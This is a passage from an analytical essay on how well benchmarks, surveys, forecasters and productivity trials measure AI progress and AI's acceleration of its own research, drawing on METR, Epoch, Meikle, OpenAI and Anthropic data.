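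In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger TheZvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, but says the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast also matched the points well. Outsiders cannot analyse the question much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much".

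### Charts and real work

Naam accepts that the charts may measure benchmarks correctly but argues that they badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using internal company data, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting Epoch's index into METR's units gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

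Part of this gap comes from limits that METR acknowledges. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. In one comparison, software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests.

A constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would be consistent with the trend. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 131 days, the real-work horizon would trail the benchmark horizon by 22 months but grow just as fast. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore more important. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply.

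Whether that is true depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives a rough estimate of both horizons:

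| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's published trends, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The 80% estimates are less reliable because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation, but ambiguous or impossible requests could plausibly explain the difference. If they make up 15% of all requests, no system can succeed more than 85% of the time even on the shortest tasks, and the 80% horizon stays short however capable the system becomes. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards for this but could only guess at the size of the effect.

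Changes in the work researchers give agents could also distort the trend in OpenAI's figures. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the progress. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of tasks could move the average without any change in ability.

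Whether AI research can accelerate itself depends most on whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to work that requires judgment, such as choosing what to study next. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so scores on benchmarks with checkable answers may improve faster than research ability as a whole. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This suggests a real gap between the two kinds of work, but it doesn't show whether the designs are getting better, because a model could improve a great deal and still produce nothing useful.

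## How well the public, experts and forecasters have predicted AI progress

People who misjudge compound interest may misjudge AI progress in the same way. Meikle and Bonner (2024), in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, looked for this in two online experiments with 161 and 151 Americans. In the first, participants rated how positive they felt about imagined futures 20 years ahead, including one in which AI systems are more intelligent than humans. These ratings don't measure whether people expect that future. Meikle and Bonner report that people underestimated AI because of exponential growth bias, and that they rejected unwelcome results of rapid progress even when those results followed from a growth rate they had predicted themselves.

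This is thin evidence for such a broad claim. Even in a random sample, a percentage based on 151 people has a margin of error of about eight points, and people who sign up for online studies are not a random sample. The growth rate is a harder problem. Keren could work out the right answer because he told his subjects that prices rose by 70% a year, but nobody knows by what percentage AI becomes more intelligent each year, or what such a percentage would mean. An experiment like this can show that people's answers are inconsistent with each other, but not that their forecasts are wrong.

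### Accepting the rate but not the result

Meikle had tried a similar design on 802 people in his 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*. Participants first chose how many times more intelligent humans are than computers, or computers than humans. They then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%. After seeing what their answers implied for 50 years later, they rated their agreement with that result from 1 to 7.

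Someone who answered that humans were "one thousand times" more intelligent than computers, and that computers would improve by 50% a year, learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans after 50 years. If she had chosen 25%, the next option down, the figure would have been about 70. If she had hesitated between the two rates, she could reasonably take 600,000 as a sign that she had picked the wrong one. She had also never said that the rate would last for 50 years.

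To separate wishful thinking from such doubts, Meikle asked some participants about chimpanzees instead of humans. Average agreement that computers would surpass the species was 4.54 for chimpanzees and 4.29 for humans, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, and both averages were above the midpoint of 4. Among the 318 participants who had chosen a rate of 50% or more, the gap was wider, at 4.89 against 4.31. Meikle attributes the gap to motivated reasoning, but people may also find it more plausible that computers already outdo chimpanzees, which would make a large future lead less surprising whatever they hope for.

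Another of Meikle's experiments is better evidence of motivated reasoning. He asked 639 people how much they agreed with statements such as that by 2060 computers and robots will be able to do most tasks that humans do today. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain statements, 4.15 for versions that mentioned a benefit, such as freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 for versions that mentioned a harm, such as mass unemployment. Some participants may have thought that unemployment was a less likely result than freedom, but motivated reasoning would also lower agreement in this way.

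Meikle also expected unwelcome consequences to make exponential growth bias worse, but a further experiment with 909 people found no significant sign of this. People did agree less with the forecasts that assumed faster growth, but computers would take over essentially all jobs by 2055 in the fast-growth forecast and by 4516 in the slow-growth one. The later date is easier to accept because it leaves almost 2,500 more years for this to happen.

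### What people thought AI could already do

Meikle asked a separate group of 455 people to guess, without calculating, how much $1 would grow to at various rates of return. He measured their errors in dollars, so the errors would rise with the rate of return even if everyone missed by the same percentage. The fourth column corrects for this.

| Growth per year | Correct value after 20 years | Median error | Median error as a share of the correct value | People who guessed too low |
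|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | $3.73 | 55% | 61% |
| 25% | $87 | $66 | 76% | 80% |
| 50% | $3,325 | $3,285 | 99% | 98% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | $1.03 million | 98% | 92% |

Even an explanation of the bias can understate exponential growth. In *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, a University of Kansas press release on the 2024 paper, Meikle says a penny doubled 64 times would be worth more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

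His results about AI itself are less consistent. In September 2017, he asked 213 people when computers or robots would be able to do various tasks, or whether they already could. He considered four of the tasks already achieved.

| Task | Year completed, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
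| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

More than half of the participants thought each of these achievements was still in the future. This shows that they underrated AI, but not that they misjudged growth. Someone who had not heard that the poker program Libratus beat four professionals that year would give a late date however well she understood compound growth. The cancer task is also debatable, since the dissertation's main example is an IBM system that mostly recommended the same treatments as doctors.

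Meikle asked 388 laypeople when they expected human-level AI, and their dates were earlier than those experts had given. If exponential growth bias had made laypeople expect slow AI progress, their dates should have been later. Their median date for a 50% chance that AI could do most human jobs as well as a typical person was 2040, compared with 2045 for experts in an earlier survey. For a 90% chance, the dates were 2055 and 2075. Laypeople also expected a computer to pass an hour-long Turing test, a typed conversation in which it passes for a person, ten years sooner than experts did. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered several years earlier and one of the two expert groups had only 21 members.

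The laypeople's late dates probably reflect how closely they followed the news, and their early dates probably reflect a general impression that AI would make major advances. They didn't need to extrapolate a curve to give either kind of answer.

Meikle mentions one forecast on which laypeople expected much slower progress than experts. In a pilot study, 100 people gave 2055 as the median date by which self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, told Meikle that it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030, and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. In 2025, self-driving cars covered only a tiny share of the miles driven in the United States.

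### Benchmark forecasts before ChatGPT

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, predicted scores on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares the forecasts with the results:

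| Benchmark | Best score before the contest | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters considered a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

Exponential growth bias probably does not explain why the superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, because there was no exponential trend to project. The researchers who created MATH had found that scores rose very slowly as models got larger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better methods. The superforecasters' prediction that the score would nearly double in a year was therefore not conservative compared with that trend. They went wrong by assuming that no much better method would arrive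 within the year.

Steinhardt's forecasts improved with practice. In mid-2022, he published ranges for AI benchmark scores in July 2023. The actual scores fell near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

Others were slower to adjust. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included superforecasters and specialists in AI and other risks. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants refined their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for well-argued reasons. Steinhardt thinks the machine-learning researchers predicted AI progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks reasonably well, but the superforecasters again guessed too low. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad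 in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

The experts and superforecasters also predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Planned Obsolescence post, expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. One commenter noted that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their estimate after discussion, which moved it further from Cotra's.

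This matters for predictions of advanced AI because models of AI progress use spending as an input. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the figures Epoch AI used in one such model. Yearly growth in spending accounted for more of the difference in results than any other input, closely followed by the pace of algorithmic progress. Epoch could also use research published after the tournament closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

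Surveys of AI researchers have a more mixed record. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers after ChatGPT's release and concluded that they were "just right" overall. Cotra also finds them reasonably accurate, though AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in language and programming, and slower in games and robotics. The forecasts in a repeat of the survey in mid-2022 were less accurate. Researchers expected AI to need years for tasks such as writing a high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could do within months.

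### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would stand at the end of 2025. (When OpenAI's o3 model raised a record around the time of the survey, the table gives the higher score.)

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
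| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on OSWorld and Cybench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. For Cybench, Epoch found that some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend, and that many expected companies to avoid reporting scores that would make their models look dangerous.

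Epoch was puzzled that SWE-bench scores had not come closer to 90%, and doubted that faulty questions were the reason. OpenAI's February 2026 audit makes that explanation more likely. It found defective tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it checked, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The forecasters may have judged the models' progress well but overestimated the quality of the test.

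Forecasts underestimated revenue the most. Many of the people who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so they were thinking in multiples, not linearly. They also started from an outdated figure, but most of the error came from assuming too low a growth rate. Tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

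The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited these forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of the public or of AI experts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Those who expected this were no more accurate about 2025 than the rest, so accuracy about next year's benchmarks is weak evidence of accuracy about the next decade.

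### Dates for human-level AI

Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find the same shift towards earlier dates in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. They warn that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than any one date.

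If forecasters repeatedly revise in the same direction, they were probably underreacting before. But their forecasts rely on much of the same information, and most, such as a forecast of 2047, can't be scored yet.

Some people have moved their AI timelines later. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* says that METR's first time-horizon paper was one of the few things in two years that had shortened its writer's timeline, and that almost everything else had lengthened it. Other predictions have been too early. According to Gizmodo, Elon Musk expected in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours.

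The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the project, which recruits the prominent experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. The average expert on the panel expects slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. In 2026, however, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

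### Forecasting an acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of AI methods, so doubling both quadruples it. The threshold would be met if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

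Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, a millionfold in total. A threefold acceleration would then mean a millionfold increase in two years, or a thousandfold each year. A participant who took "three times as fast" to mean thirtyfold a year would be judging a much weaker claim. METR found signs in participants' written reasons that some had understood the terms differently.

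| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Without conditions | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' probability of an acceleration more than doubled on the condition that a system could outdo researchers on month-long projects, while the experts' hardly changed. It seems unlikely that such a system would have so little effect on the experts' expectations, and medians from eight people can hide large changes in both directions. The experts did think an acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

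Experts and superforecasters could agree about the pace of AI progress and still disagree about its effects. Experts gave a median probability of over 18% to each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a halving of world energy use in one year. Superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained, so it does not come mainly from how they extrapolate growth.

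### Exponential blindness as an explanation

Some commentators see the underestimates as a single error. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls the repeated underestimation of AI progress "exponential blindness". Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, titled a widely shared September 2025 post "Failing to understand the exponential, again". According to the description of the podcast *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, he expects a smooth, fast rise in the near term without a sudden break.

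The preprint by Ge and colleagues is a poor example of blindness to exponential growth, though the Foundation for American Innovation uses it as one. Ge and colleagues questioned whether the growth would stay exponential, which is different from misjudging where an exponential leads. New models soon overtook the S-curve they fitted, but it was a forecast that others could check.

If people underestimate AI progress because they expect linear growth, their errors should be largest for quantities that can keep compounding, and they should underestimate progress in every field. Benchmark scores cannot compound for long because they stop at 100%, and the 2025 forecasters were much closer on most benchmarks than on revenue. That fits the explanation, although the forecasters' written reasons do not. Progress in robotics and games was slower than forecast, which fits it poorly.

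The tournament's forecast of training costs is the best candidate for exponential growth bias. Suppose the most expensive training run costs $50 million, up from $25 million a year earlier. If costs kept doubling every year, a run eight years later would cost $12.8 billion. Someone who assumed linear growth would add $25 million a year and expect $250 million. The tournament's highest figure, $180 million, is lower still. If its forecasters faced a trend like this, either they had an extreme form of the bias or they believed companies would soon stop increasing their budgets, which is a judgment about business rather than a failure to understand compounding.

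Whether a trend is exponential also depends on the unit of measurement. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to hours of time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. A person who finds that absurd and expects steady gains may be measuring progress in something closer to points on Epoch's index.

New methods better explain the errors in the MATH forecasts, and perhaps the failure to foresee ChatGPT. They are hard to predict by extending a curve of past scores, which shows only what the old methods achieved. Companies can also push scores up by training for benchmarks that attract attention, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. The SWE-bench forecasters allowed for this targeted effort, but their forecasts were too high.

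*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* describes its writer's earlier assumption that AI companies' revenue growth would slow down, because growth at ordinary software companies peaks and then levels off after a year or two. The assumption was reasonable given the long record of similar companies, but it turned out wrong when Anthropic tripled its revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Projecting the new pace forward would also be risky, since tripling every quarter means an 81-fold increase in a year.

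People may also remember underestimates of AI progress better than overestimates. ChatGPT's essays made headlines, but robots' continuing failure to fold laundry did not. Early milestones can also be noticed sooner than late ones. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 32 milestones a 50% chance of happening by 2030. About 16 should happen by then, some of them by 2026. A critic in 2026 can list those as years ahead of schedule, but no milestone can be listed as late until after 2030.

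A sharper test would apply Meikle and Bonner's design to AI time horizons. Researchers could ask people how often they expect the time horizon to double over the next two years, and separately what they expect it to be at the end. Someone who expects a doubling every four months but only a sixfold increase has compounded incorrectly, since six doublings make a 64-fold increase. If someone instead expects the doublings to slow down and gives a final figure that matches, their answer is a forecast about AI, and only later measurements can show whether it was too low.

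## How developers and researchers judge their own speed-up

Engineers and researchers at AI companies see what AI contributes to their work before outside forecasters do. To estimate their speed-up, they have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, because hardly anyone does a task twice from scratch. The best tests of such guesses involve open-source software developers and ordinary people doing small tasks.

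### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers. The developers chose 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

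The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts' forecasts were even further off, although they were paid more for better ones. Economics experts predicted a 39% saving and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers were reasonable judges of their work in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. But they misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They may have noticed that they were typing less but overlooked the scattered minutes of waiting. This could explain the error,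 but Becker and colleagues did not test it.

The slowdown was measured only on projects that averaged over a million lines of code, had strict standards, and were very familiar to the developers. Becker and colleagues think AI could help much more on new projects or unfamiliar code, and AI systems have improved greatly since early 2025. The confidence interval ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown, but even if the true figure was 2%, developers who thought AI had saved them 20% of their time were far off.

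METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. If AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to 12 minutes each, it saves her 18% of her time. But if she withholds those two tasks, the trial measures no benefit. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

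Developers seem to have some sense of which tasks AI speeds up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is weaker evidence that it saves time, because people may prefer an easier method even if it is slower. In the early-2025 trial, some developers said AI made their work less effortful.

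### Simple tasks

People also overestimate how much time AI saves on small tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 Americans, using tasks that each took less than five minutes without AI, such as adding two numbers or summarising an article. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them, either alone or with a chatbot.

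| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided time well, and almost all of their error was in predicting their time with AI. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average, longer than people expected the whole task to take. On the easier tasks, people were ten seconds slower with AI.

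Experience with AI made people's judgments worse, at least in the short run. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. The AI group was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues measured this within one session, so they cannot say whether people would learn over several months.

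Adding 27 and 56 has little in common with AI research, and the time it takes to write a prompt matters much less when AI then works for hours. The type of error carries over better. People knew how fast they were on their own but ignored the work of using the tool, and a researcher who delegates an experiment to AI also has to specify it, wait for it and check it.

### Faster work and more valuable work

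Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Both answers can be right. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on experiments that AI does not speed up. In the other half, she uses AI to make charts that would have taken her 100 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. But she would never have made most of those charts by hand, and they are worth only as much to her project as 28 hours of her usual work. Her week is worth 48 hours of usual work, so it is 1.2 times as valuable.

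METR suspects that even the lower answers are too high. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents were not a random sample.

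AI companies have used similar surveys as evidence about their own speed. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for two Claude models and polled 130 on Slack for Mythos. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its size, its wording and people's poor record on such questions.

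### What AI companies count

Companies also publish measures that do not depend on how fast their staff think they are working. Anthropic released several in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, and OpenAI did so in *Research acceleration*.

| Measure | What it covers | Who judges it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Share of the code Anthropic adds to its software | Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 |
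| Research that Claude "leads" | Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude carries out under human supervision | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
| Pace of progress | Whether AI has caused a sustained doubling | Anthropic | No, as of September 2026 |
| "Automated research intern" | Whether AI can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI | Yes, as of September 2026 |

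The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to misread. *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?* fairly cites it to show how indispensable Anthropic's coding agent has become, but it is much weaker evidence of speed. If a team writes 100,000 lines a month and its agents add another 400,000, AI's share is 80%, even if most of the new lines are unnecessary. In the early-2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code for the same amount of planned work and still took longer.

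Claude's share of research is a more relevant measure, but it cannot keep growing at its recent rate. It rose at least 26-fold in six months, to 26%, and another fourfold rise would take it past 100%. By the bottleneck formula, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast if AI did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed. AI also helps with work it does not lead, so the total speed-up could be larger. The mix of tasks may also change if researchers give AI small jobs they would once have skipped.

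Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the highest level on Anthropic's scale, full autonomy, was still at 0%. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, while people continue to do the work between tasks that is hard to write down. People would then remain a bottleneck even if all tasks were automated. He bases this partly on software companies, many of which now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers.

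The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads also depend on demand for software, so they are a poor guide to whether a more efficient training method would improve an AI model. The gap between activity and releases is more relevant, because code in any organisation has to go through testing, review and decisions about what to build.

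OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern is narrower than it sounds. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents succeeded at 35% of these tasks, they completed fewer than 18% without help.

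### Whether the pace has changed

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that a rapid takeoff should be visible in results but is not. He reads OpenAI's success on real research tasks as flat, which fits the company's 80% time horizon but not its 50% horizon.

METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is evidence against Naam's wider claim. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and believed that AI's help explained much of the change. The faster benchmark progress was measured, but the share due to AI is METR's judgment, and its team partly disagreed about it.

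This need not contradict Anthropic's statement that AI had not caused a sustained doubling. Suppose the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI caused two thirds of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.6 times, less than a doubling. Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy also depends on the definition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met if overall progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks both conditions are already met. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

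ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also said the company redacted details of METR's report because they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

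A doubled pace could be a single step up, or the beginning of an acceleration that feeds itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for the second. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

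Research effort combines staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Under steady growth, the return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, while computing power accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows about threefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the return to research is 1. If it grows tenfold, the return is about 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues cite published estimates of efficiency growth at both rates.

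They measure AI capability with Epoch's index and find that the feedback sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived is 9% a point. At Epoch's pace, the index rises ten points in about nine months, which would make research 2.4 times as productive at 9% a point and four times as productive at 15%.

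The estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work, so errors in those reports carry over to it. METR's survey implies a lower figure. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. Spread over the 14 points that Epoch's index gains in a typical year, that increase is only about 3% a point. However, most respondents did not work at leading AI companies, where gains may be larger. The threshold is also uncertain. If the return to research were twice what Cunningham and colleagues assume and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9% estimate.

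Even feedback above the threshold may not last. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, half of it for a process that AI can improve and half for one it cannot. If AI repeatedly halves the cost of the first process, the total falls to $75 million, then $62.5 million, then about $56 million, but never below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. An engineer working on the first process would see steady progress throughout, even as the total cost levelled off.

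To narrow these estimates, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research.

### Who is likely to make which error

Engineers see the code AI writes for them, but they may not see the time a colleague spends reviewing it or the delay when a training run holds up another team. The 2025 trial suggests that they can overestimate their gains even on work they do entirely themselves. METR recommends that companies survey managers and productivity researchers instead, since they may see more of the process. That is a reasonable guess, but METR has not tested whether managers judge better.

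Company leaders have more information but also more at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR studied it, and investors may like to hear that AI is improving itself. The same claim can also bring regulation and stricter duties under the company's own policy, so leaders have reasons not to exaggerate as well. In *Import AI 477*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) considers it evident that the singularity is in its early stages. He acknowledges that he both narrates AI's progress and helps cause it. His position gives him information that others lack, but it is also a reason to check his claim against other evidence.

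People who know that self-reports are inflated may correct too far. According to TheZvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The tools have improved since the 2025 trial, so a sceptic who still relies on its result could miss a real change.

Insiders may also get used to gradual change. No study here tests that directly, but the rise in the survey answers from 1.3 to 2 in a year works out to less than 4% a month, too little for most people to notice from one month to the next. METR's respondents forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Repeating the previous year's gain would give 2.7, and repeating its percentage growth would give 3.1. The respondents may have expected bottlenecks to slow the gains, or they may have underestimated compounding in their own work.

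## How the public and governments have met warnings about accelerating AI

If people play down AI because the danger seems distant, a closer date should worry them more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing people in jobs from software engineering to nursing. Each group read a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no date.

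Shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss, according to the abstract reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). The three groups together worried somewhat more than the control group, but they were no more likely to support retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that expected dates of job loss barely changed and that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable.

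Normalcy bias could produce this result, but so could well-founded doubt. By December 2026 there was no clear evidence of widespread job losses, so people who doubted the 2026 date were right. Others may have learned little from an early date because they already expected one. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, the median American thought AI would have "general intelligence" within two years.

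Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 for a larger preregistered experiment. Their discussion paper, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, has not gone through peer review. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene, although only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction.

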